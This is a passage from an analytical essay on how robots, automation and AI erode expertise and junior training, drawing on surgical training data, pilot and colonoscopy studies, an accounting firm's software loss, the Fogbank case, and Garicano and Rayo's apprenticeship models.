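Robots are only one reason trainees operate less. US rules cut residents' working weeks from as much as 120 hours to 80. A study of veterans' hospitals found that general surgery trainees' autonomy in the operating room had fallen by up to 75 percent over two decades. Another found that residents were the main surgeon in 3.7 percent of chest operations in 2004 but only 0.5 percent in 2019. That drop coincided with the spread of robots in chest surgery, but residents were already rarely the main surgeon in 2004.

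Nobody has shown that surgeons trained this way are worse. In *Today's Robotic Surgery Turns Surgical Trainees Into Spectators*, Beane cites a survey of 50 randomised trials in which patients did about as well after robotic surgery as after other methods, and calls it "something of a miracle" that they did not do worse. But the trials did not compare surgeons who trained before the robot with those who trained after it. A surgeon who graduates with too little practice may catch up in a fellowship or on her first patients. To find out whether this training produces worse surgeons, researchers would have to match trainees' console records with the results of patients they operate on years later.

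### Second consoles, simulators and case counts

Beane saw no notable increase in residents' time at the controls in hospitals that had a second console, the most obvious fix. Intuitive already sold one during his fieldwork. It lets an attending hand over control as a driving instructor does in a dual-control car.

Later results are better. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* (Rahul, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 studies. In one, on hysterectomies, fellows (surgeons taking further training after residency) operated for a median of 54 minutes when the robot had two consoles and 39 when it had one. Two-console operations were also longer, so the fellows' share of the time the robot was attached rose only from about 46 to 49 percent in the raw medians, but they performed more of the steps. In another study of 381 robotic prostate operations, chief residents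 did more than half of each operation. Complications during surgery fell from 8.6 percent with one console to 1.5 percent with two, and operations were 51 minutes shorter.

The prostate study is the most relevant here because Kristen was shut out of the same operation. It shows that a surgeon can use a robot without excluding the trainee. It is weaker evidence that the second console made surgery safer, because the hospital did not assign patients to consoles at random and other things may have improved at the same time. The only randomised trial in the review tested 40 medical students on stitching exercises and found no significant difference in speed. Rahul and colleagues call for long-term follow-up of whether trainees keep their skills and can operate independently.

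Having the equipment does not guarantee that trainees get to practise. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) analysed 59 lung operations at Ohio State University in 2022 and 2023, all of which used two consoles. Before using a console, trainees had to earn a certificate, assist at the bedside in ten cases and pass 13 simulator modules. The robot recorded who was moving the instruments and for how long. Most employers lack this kind of record of junior practice.

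Junior residents accounted for 2 percent of the time the instruments were in use, and senior trainees for 23 percent. The seniors accounted for only 15 percent of the distance the arms moved. They did at least half the work by time in just 6 of the 42 operations that included a senior trainee. Attendings gave them about 40 percent of an easy step, cutting a ligament below the lung, but only 10 to 14 percent of the dissection around the pulmonary artery, where a slip is dangerous.

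A committed chest surgery trainee probably gets more practice than these figures show. Half of the eight senior trainees were emergency surgery fellows on an elective, and the study left out simpler lung operations, which are easier to hand over. Operations in which trainees did more were not significantly longer or more expensive, although patients lost slightly more blood. With 59 cases, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it gives little reason to think hospitals save much by keeping trainees away from the controls. Guo and colleagues, some of whom work for Intuitive, report that their department's training culture has begun to shift since they saw the numbers, but so far they have only anecdotal evidence.

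Many hospitals lack equipment for training surgeons on robots. In the Italian survey *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, 54 percent of 735 trainees and young attendings had no second console at their center, and 42 percent had no usable simulation software. About 46 percent in general surgery said experienced surgeons did not teach them adequately, compared with 14 percent in urology, where robots have been in use longest.

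Required case numbers have changed less than the technology. ACGME accredits US residencies, and its *General Surgery including FAQs* (2026) requires general surgery residents to complete at least 850 major operations. Every program must include simulation, though the simulators need not be realistic, and programs "should", rather than must, provide access to emerging technology. Trinity Health Michigan's *2024-2025 Graduating Resident Class ACGME Defined Category Case Numbers* (2025) lists the minimums for each type of operation, including 100 basic and 75 complex laparoscopic (keyhole) operations, but has no line for robotic ones. Trinity's graduates averaged 1,117 major operations, well above the minimum, but an employer cannot tell from that total how long any of them spent at a robot's controls.

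A national US curriculum for robotic surgery is developing slowly. A Defense Department grant and money from Intuitive funded an earlier course, Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery, according to the Institute for Surgical Excellence's *Robotic Surgery*. The surgeons' society SAGES took over the course in July 2025 and is updating it. SAGES's *Strategic Planning Document for Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery Program* (2025) schedules trials at three to five institutions from December 2026 and a public launch in 2028, ten years after Beane's study first appeared. The plan raises a possible mandate for training programs as an open question.

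Ireland's plans go further. RCSI's *A New Era in Surgical Training* announces a three-year national program, across specialties, that checks whether trainees have completed a minimum number of simulator hours. *Development of a robotic training curriculum for visceral and gastrointestinal surgical trainees*, which describes a curriculum drafted by European experts, puts more weight on real operations. The experts agreed that trainees should take on harder cases step by step until a trainer signs them off as safe and independent. This is closer to the practice residents lost, because a resident who has prepared on a simulator still needs the attending to let her use the console.

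### Junior analysts at an investment bank

The same separation can happen where no patient is at risk. Callen Anthony of New York University spent two years observing four groups in an investment bank as they valued companies for mergers and acquisitions. Software had begun to do part of the analysis.

In Beane's summary of her findings, junior analysts at one firm increasingly pulled raw reports from systems that collected financial data from the web, and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted the valuations without the analysts. This kept beginners' mistakes away from clients and saved the partners from explaining their work, but the analysts did not learn how to value a company from start to finish. As in the operating room, each senior person's choice was sensible at the time, but the harm would come later.

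One group ignored the emerging practice. Its analysts still pulled the reports, but then worked through the analysis with the partners. The work went more slowly, and because the analysts had to handle many methods quickly, they introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. But they also came to understand the companies, the industry and the whole valuation process, and discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

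That discovery relates to what *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) calls black boxing, or trusting a tool without understanding how it works. Anthony's dissertation, *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018), starts by observing that such tools contain assumptions that workers used to make themselves. An analyst who builds a valuation by hand has to choose, say, how fast sales will grow, and can defend or change the figure, while one who forwards a report may not know that anyone chose it.

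The people who did the whole job found a fault that affected the current work, so the bank had a reason besides training to keep its analysts involved. Toyota benefited in a similar way from its hand welders. But this is one group in one bank, and it may have had more curious analysts or more patient partners to begin with. Beane says the usual arrangement diminished the firm's future capability. That is a reasonable prediction, but testing it would require following the analysts from each group until some became partners.

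### When juniors teach seniors

New technology can also make the senior person a beginner. Beane and Anthony (2024), in *Inverted Apprenticeship*, point out that rank and practical expertise normally go together, but that senior people can lack expertise in a new tool. They then have to learn the tool while keeping their position, and they may learn it from their juniors.

This seems to give trainees something to trade for time with an expert. When urology residents rotated into less experienced departments, attendings let them operate and even asked for their advice. The residents got practice because they knew more about the robot than their supervisors did, but for the same reason nobody in the room could properly correct them.

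A better exchange was possible in the bank's unusual group, where analysts used the software every day, partners knew how deals worked, and each could learn from the other while they did the valuation together. A young lawyer who shows a partner how to use an AI system could gain in the same way if the two then review a contract together. But if she only explains which buttons to press, the partner learns to work without her.

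## Aviation, medicine, accounting and weapons: expertise lost after it was gained

The surgeons who kept the robot's controls to themselves at least stayed in practice. When a machine takes over an expert's own work, the expert stops practising too, but may still have to step in when the machine fails. The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the people who run industrial plants and took some of her examples from aircraft cockpits.

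### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

An engineer who automates a plant may regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. But the operator still has to do the tasks the engineer can't automate, watch the machine, and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over is hard because physical skills fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a beginner again. He also knows less about what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that much time. He also needs more skill than ordinary running required,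 because he takes over only when something has gone wrong.

After about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, and then asking the operator to check that the computer is right.

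She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or training them on simulators if managers found that idea laughable. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

The paper is a five-page argument and does not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. Later researchers have tried to measure both, most thoroughly with pilots.

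### Airline pilots

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. Airline pilots today have a different problem. They fly constantly, but computers do much of the work.

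*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to move the controls) switched off. When the researchers switched both off, the pilots still flew well. During the arrival they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses and missed 15 percent of assigned speeds, compared with 8 percent on autopilot. In such a small sample, that difference could easily be due to chance.

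The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the aircraft's position, so the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and charts, which none of them had practised recently. Nearly all could still work the radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Only one finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height on the chart.

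In another test the researchers secretly blocked the system that measures airspeed. Every pilot noticed something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

During normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they "set it and forget it." That fits Bainbridge, but the estimate is rough because there were only 16 volunteers, and the pilots who daydreamed may already have been weaker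 navigators. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the researchers inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' reports of thorough early training.

Handling skills may also be less durable than this study suggests. In 2016, Haslbeck and Hoermann reported that among 126 airline pilots tested in simulators, those with less recent practice at flying by hand flew less precisely.

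Regulators have made some practice compulsory. In the United States, pilots can fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but the limit is six months for flying on instruments, which takes more thought. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. That November, after several fatal crashes, it issued a rule that gave airlines until 2019 to start training pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed, through instrument departures and arrivals, and with unreliable airspeed readings.

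The airspeed exercise is close to the failure that troubled the 747 pilots, but such practice does not always help. Pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues think airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, the weakness Bainbridge saw in simulators.

### Doctors who look for polyps

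In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for small growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the examination. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems now mark suspected polyps on the screen.

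*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether AI was used, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. The researchers compared these with unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced.

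| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors using the AI found adenomas no more often than they had without it a few months earlier, so the AI seemed to help only when compared with unaided detection after its introduction.

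The study was observational, and the AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent on this. The patients also differed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

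Rates fell most at the centers where they had started highest, which would happen if those centers had partly been lucky in the first period. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so it isn't clear that they were missing the dangerous ones.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had practised medicine for 28 years on average and were still doing nearly half their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, the doctors were unlikely to forget how to spot a polyp. The researchers suggest instead that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the doctors might recover quickly once they knew about the problem, whereas a pilot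 who has forgotten how to navigate needs retraining.

In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favorable reading. They think doctors who can count on AI to spot polyps may shift their attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data cannot test this, because they don't show whether the doctors got better at other tasks. In a reply to this and other letters, three of the study's researchers described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

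Two other studies found no such decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses work by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors at a single center for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Detection without AI did not get worse, and it improved among doctors who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients. However, the research team included developers of the AI system.

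However, a letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors in Okumura's data found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. That would be a serious fault in the tool, but a different problem from doctors becoming less skilled at working without it.

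The most direct test so far comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent after losing it.

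In the Norwegian trial, their odds of finding a polyp after losing the AI were 0.93 times their starting odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in Poland was 0.70, which is below this interval, so a fall that large looks unlikely in Norway. The two studies are not quite comparable, because the Polish count included smaller growths, which are easier to miss. But together with Okumura's results, the Norwegian trial makes it hard to treat the Polish fall as a general effect of using AI.

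### An accounting firm that dropped its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes accountants whose software did almost all of one part of their job. They used it for seven years, with no days of working unaided, until their firm took it away.

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, is based in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value every year. Companies in that country calculate this loss, called depreciation, differently for their accounts and for tax. Unless someone tracks the difference, it grows over the years and becomes hard to trace. The rules give little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

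In 2008 AccComp bought a program that calculated depreciation and filled in a copy of the tax form. It almost never made mistakes. One experienced accountant said "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely asked it to. When the tax office sent questions, one of them pasted in the answers the program suggested. Only one employee attended outside training, and was supposed to keep the others up to date, but one colleague remembered not paying attention because the program already handled whatever the trainer was explaining.

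In 2015 AccComp's managers decided to replace the program and the company's main accounting system with one standard system. They had not realised how much the accountants relied on the program. The employee with the training disliked the decision and soon left. Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had been recording the gap between the two kinds of depreciation, because the accountants did not know that the old program had done it for them. AccComp had to hire consultants from the program's vendor to find the errors.

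The accountants then taught themselves the work again. They studied old client files, tried to reconstruct the program's logic from spreadsheets, and read the program's manual and the tax rules. Managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based this account on 25 interviews with 16 people and did not test anyone's skill. They were studying automation in general and found the problem by chance, when three accountants mentioned that they were struggling. The case shows how such a loss can happen, but not how often it does. Firms that never drop their software may have the same weakness without knowing it.

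AccComp also differs from Bainbridge's plants in that the program left the accountants no hard cases and did not break down. For seven years, their loss of skill therefore did the firm no visible harm. But it made AccComp dependent on the vendor, which became expensive when the managers wanted to change systems.

### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

An organisation can also lose a skill because it stops making something, without any machine taking over. The United States held its last nuclear test in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked what would happen to the ability to design the bombs. They interviewed designers from the American weapons laboratories, who said their work depended heavily on judgment, for example in deciding how far to trust a computer simulation or whether a small change to a component matters.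 Designers learned this judgment from older colleagues and from the results of real tests.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped for long enough, and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be uninvented. A country could build them again, but it would have to rediscover part of the knowledge. As evidence, they pointed to the Soviet Union and Britain, which both needed years to build a bomb even though Soviet spies had obtained a description of the American plutonium bomb and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This evidence is only suggestive, because both countries also had to build the plants that make plutonium.

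Fogbank is a more recent case. It is a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. The United States stopped making it in 1989, but about a decade later the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The production problems cost $69 million and delayed the refurbished warheads by at least a year.

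Better records would not have been enough. According to an account from Los Alamos, also published in 2009, the new Fogbank had faults even after engineers had recreated the old process. They eventually found that the original material had depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed from one of the ingredients. The workers of the 1980s had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded this or taught it to anyone. Nobody at the old plant had even tacit knowledge, in Polanyi's sense, of why the process worked, so it was reliable only as long as nothing changed.

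### Who noticed, and whether it mattered

The government's weapons managers identified Fogbank as a major risk years in advance but still had problems with it. The other groups had less warning. AccComp learned of its problem from clients and the tax office. Fortune (2025) reports that the result in Poland surprised even Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study.

Such losses are easy to miss because organisations usually measure how well people work with the machine. A hospital that records only its overall detection rate cannot tell whether its doctors are getting worse without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track results with and without AI separately, and schedule periods when doctors work without it. This would take little extra effort where the AI is already off on some days, but an accounting firm would have to do some of the work twice.

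Recovery seems to depend on how much of the old knowledge is still available. AccComp had its old files, the vendor's consultants and a head of department who could still do the calculations herself, and it recovered in about two years. The Fogbank engineers had few records and almost no experienced colleagues, and they did not succeed until around 2008, nearly two decades after production stopped. No one has measured how long pilots or endoscopists would need to recover their skills.

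Overall results can improve even as people lose a skill. Flying became much safer over the decades as pilots handed more of it to computers. Barnett and Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Automation contributed to this, as did better engines, air traffic control and training. Airlines could accept some loss of skill because automation prevented more accidents than the loss caused.

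The same may be true of the accountants. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that their manager blamed the trouble on complacency and still considered the software highly beneficial.

It is uncertain whether the benefits of AI in colonoscopy outweigh the harms. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites pooled results from more than 30,000 people in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. Detection of advanced growths rose only from 11.5 to 12.7 percent, and current guidelines do not firmly recommend for or against routine use. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials overstate the benefit. If doctors who are used to AI do worse on days without it, a trial that compares those days with AI days will make AI look better than it is.

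### People who never had the skill

The pilots, the Polish doctors and the weapons designers had all learned their work before they stopped practising it. Their cases show that expertise has to be maintained, but they are much weaker evidence about beginners who start with the machine, such as the surgical residents who watched robotic operations from the side. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about handling skills assumes that pilots master those skills first, and may not hold if airlines reduce early training.

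In 1983, Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. If she was right, a plant that seems safe under its first operators can become dangerous when they retire.

AccComp had a mild version of this problem. Two of its accountants joined at about the time it introduced the software. They could handle standard cases but never learned the difficult ones as well as their senior colleague had, although they were legally responsible for many clients' records. Once the software was gone, they had to learn some of the work for the first time.

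The Norwegian trial also included seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found polyps in 31.9 percent of examinations before they had AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after the researchers removed it. But the doctors who did most of the examinations in the last phase had found more polyps than the others from the start. Adjusting for differences between doctors eliminated almost all of the rise between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors' unaided performance neither improved nor declined.

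Staying at the same level is good news for an experienced doctor but may not be for a beginner, who might be expected to improve with practice in the well over a year between the first and last phases. The result is less certain because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no group of beginners who worked without AI throughout, so it is unclear whether the AI held these doctors back or they would have stayed at the same level anyway.

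## Why employers train juniors, and how AI changes the bargain

Someone has to pay for beginners to learn. Toyota could expect to keep the people it trained, but many employers lose a junior just as she becomes useful. In the early 1960s, the American economist Gary Becker worked out how this affects employers' willingness to train.

### Becker's problem

Suppose a firm spends $60,000 teaching an analyst to value companies, which makes her work worth $50,000 a year more. Valuing companies is a general skill, so a rival would gain the same $50,000 a year by hiring her. The rival has no training bill to recover and can offer her almost all of the gain as salary. The first firm has to match the offer or lose her, and either way it does not get its $60,000 back.

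The Gatsby Foundation's *Economics of Apprenticeship* presents training as a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If two firms both trained analysts, both would have skilled staff. But each would rather hire analysts the other has trained, so neither trains any.

Becker argued that the worker has to pay for the training, since she gets the higher salary. She usually pays by accepting a wage below the value of her work. If the analyst produces $90,000 of work in a year and earns $60,000, she has put $30,000 towards her training, and after two years she has paid for all of it.

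Firms sometimes pay for training in general skills themselves, and economists after Becker explained this by flaws in the job market. A rival may not be able to tell how well an analyst has been trained, or she may find it hard to change jobs. Her employer can then pay her less than her work is worth and keep part of the gain from training her. AI does not necessarily remove this reason for training. But it does threaten the arrangement in which juniors cover the cost of their training by working for low wages, because if an AI system can do all of an analyst's work, she has no useful work to offer in return.

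### A novice who has no money and can leave

Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, model a trainee in a weaker position than Becker's. They assume that she has no cash and cannot borrow, because a lender cannot repossess what she has learned. She also cannot commit to staying. An expert who teaches her everything on the first day will therefore earn nothing from it, because she has no reason to pay him afterwards, but she produces nothing until he teaches her something.

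The expert does best to teach the junior gradually and keep everything she produces in the meantime. She puts up with this because he still has more to teach her.

A simple version shows how long training lasts. Suppose the novice's yearly output equals her knowledge, X, and a fully trained person's output is 1. She and her employer both discount the future at a rate r, so if r is 10 percent, a dollar due in a year is worth about 90 cents today. Training ends after T years. From then on she keeps all her output, which is worth 1/r to her when training ends.

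At any earlier time t she can walk out and live on what she already knows, which is worth X(t)/r. If she stays, she earns nothing until T and then has something worth 1/r. Seen from time t, that is worth exp(−r(T − t))/r, where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. So she stays as long as her knowledge is no greater than exp(−r(T − t)). The expert wants her to know as much as possible without leaving, because he keeps what she makes, and he therefore sets

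X(t) = exp(−r(T − t)).

Her knowledge grows at the rate r, which is just enough to make waiting worthwhile.

The expert's profit is the total of the apprentice's output, discounted to the start of training. Her discounted output at time t is exp(−rt) × exp(−r(T − t)), which equals exp(−rT) whatever t is. Over T years, his profit is therefore T × exp(−rT). A longer apprenticeship gives him more years of output, but each year is worth less because she has to start with less knowledge. The slope of the profit is (1 − rT) × exp(−rT), so profit is greatest when T = 1/r, where the slope is zero.

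With training of that length, she starts with X(0) = 1/e, or about 37 percent of full knowledge. The expert gives her this for free because she can't pay for it, and she earns the rest by working. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule" in the published version, *Relational knowledge transfers*. With r at 10 percent, training takes ten years, and the expert's profit is 10/e, or about 3.68 years of a fully trained person's output.

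In this model, the novice doesn't need ten years to learn. The expert could teach everything at once, and the novice would produce more from the start, but the expert teaches slowly because he profits from the delay. In *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, Fudenberg and Rayo (2019) recall a similar complaint from Adam Smith, who thought the usual seven-year apprenticeships of his day were too long and observed that apprentices who could not give their master money had to "give time".

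In the model, a seven-year apprenticeship corresponds to a discount rate of about 14 percent, which is not absurd for a young person without savings. At 5 percent, the model gives twenty years, longer than almost any real apprenticeship. The model is more useful for showing the direction of change than for predicting how long a lawyer will be an associate.

It also leaves out Harker's motive for hiring juniors, because this expert gains nothing from a trained colleague once the teaching ends. Garicano and Rayo also looked at experts who do gain, such as a law partner whose firm's reputation improves as a younger partner learns. Such experts give away more knowledge at the start.

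### The floor and the ceiling

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) describes two effects of AI on this bargain. AI takes over simple work, so a novice who knows less than the AI adds nothing by working. This sets a floor under useful knowledge. AI may also raise the ceiling by helping a fully trained person produce more. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo said the two effects are in a race. Of the first effect, he said that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

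In their model, AI's effect on training depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person using AI divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI alone. When the ratio is above e, training a junior takes a fixed amount of time and is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. When the ratio is lower, training gets shorter because the expert has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI could end training altogether.

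The derivation that follows uses their earlier model rather than the 2025 paper's equations. A footnote in the earlier model covers a novice who can produce something before anyone teaches her. If she starts below 1/e of an expert's output, nothing changes, because the expert would have given her that much knowledge anyway. If she starts above it, he gives her nothing and training begins from her current level. An AI floor can be treated nearly the same way, except that the expert has to bring her up to it before she is useful to him.

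The ratio R is b/a, where a is the floor and b is the ceiling. With no floor, the expert would start the novice at b/e and train her for 1/r years. He can still do so if a is at most b/e, so the threshold is R = e, and R must be at least that high.

If R is below e, the expert has to start her at an output of a. Her output must still grow at the rate r to keep her from leaving, so it reaches the ceiling when a × exp(rT) = b. Training therefore lasts ln(R)/r years, where ln is the natural logarithm, and his profit is a × ln(R)/r.

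The figures below are for the case where r is 10 percent and AI raises only the floor, so the ceiling stays at 1. Profit is in years of a fully trained person's output before AI, discounted to the start of training.

| Floor | Ratio | Length of training | Expert's profit | Ceiling that would restore the old profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 or lower | e or more | 10 years | 3.68 | 1 (no rise needed) |
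| 0.50 | 2 | 6.9 years | 3.47 | 1.04 |
| 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.8 years | 1.52 | 1.30 |

At a ratio of 2, the apprenticeship shortens from ten years to seven, but the expert's profit falls by only 6 percent. This is because he had been prolonging the training until an extra year added little to his profit. At a ratio of 1.2, his profit falls by 59 percent.

In both cases, a novice who finds an apprenticeship is better off than before, because she gets more knowledge free and waits less time for a full income. If apprenticeships were too long to begin with, as this model implies, shortening them somewhat is an improvement as long as experts are still willing to take novices on.

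A higher ceiling can make up the loss quite easily. Suppose AI alone produces half of what an expert used to, but also lets the expert produce 20 percent more. The ratio of ceiling to floor is then 2.4, training takes 8.8 years and the profit is 4.38, more than before AI. Even with the floor at 0.83, a ceiling of 1.30 makes up the loss, although the ratio is only about 1.6.

So a ratio above e is sufficient for training to remain as profitable as before, but it isn't necessary. Garicano's conference slides, *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025), describe apprenticeships as safe "only if" the ratio exceeds e, which is too strict on these figures. Below e, whether the expert gains or loses also depends on how much the trained person produces in total.

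A firm would find it hard to measure its own ratio. Garicano's slides and Kellogg Insight both compare the trained person with what AI produces alone, which a firm could at least try to test. The 2025 definition compares the trained person with a novice who barely beats the AI. If that novice, working with the AI, produces 50% more than the AI alone, a firm using the simpler comparison would get a ratio of 3 when the correct figure was 2. It would conclude that its training was safe even though the guarantee did not apply. The ratio would also change with every new model the firm bought.

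### What counts as a junior's output

The table credits the expert with everything a junior produces once the junior is past the floor. That is reasonable if there is plenty of work and the junior's output adds to the AI's, but less so if a firm has a fixed number of contracts to review and could have given hers to the AI. In that case she contributes only the difference between her output and what the AI would have produced.

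Suppose the expert and any rival employer value the novice at that difference, X − a. By the same steps, training returns to ten years, and the novice starts with 1/e of the gap between floor and ceiling. The expert's profit is (b − a)/(re). With the ceiling at 1, the profit is 1.84 for a floor of 0.50 and 0.61 for a floor of 0.83. Both are far below the figures in the table.

This way of counting removes the threshold at e. Training becomes less profitable whenever AI raises the floor by more than it raises the ceiling, even if the ratio is 5 or 10. The reassuring half of Garicano and Rayo's result therefore depends on juniors having work that AI would not otherwise have done. A growing firm with more clients than it can serve may have such work, but a firm using AI to cut costs probably doesn't.

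### The AI-Becker problem

Garicano also makes the argument without equations in *The AI Becker problem*, a post on Silicon Continent. In Becker's original problem, firms train too little because rivals can hire the workers they have trained. Garicano's AI Becker problem is that firms also train too little because junior employees no longer create any value while they learn.

His example is a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, she brings in $800,000 to $1.2 million, which covers her salary and leaves something for the firm even if she later goes elsewhere. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm earns nothing from her in the meantime but still risks losing her to a rival after five years. The two problems compound each other, because the income from contract review had made the risk of poaching tolerable.

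The billing figures overstate what firms earned from juniors. Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026) reports that firms lost much of this money to vague instructions, overworked memos and write-downs (hours recorded but not charged for). This fits Harker's recollection that partners often had associates' documents redone. If juniors paid for less of their training than the bills suggest, AI takes away less than Garicano fears, and firms must have had another reason to hire them.

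Garicano has been working with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu of the University of Hong Kong on what he calls the supervision threshold. Routine tasks such as drafting a standard confidentiality agreement, comparing competitors from public information or writing a script to clean up data fall below it, and AI can do them with little oversight. Noticing that an unusual deal needs its own contract language, or that AI-written code has a subtle security flaw, is work above the threshold. People whose skill is below the threshold compete with the AI and cannot check it, while people above it can use the AI to do far more than they could alone.

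An anecdote in the post shows how an employer might act on this. A technology executive told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that his company had stopped hiring software engineers below a grade that usually requires three to seven years' experience. The company left it to others to train engineers to that level.

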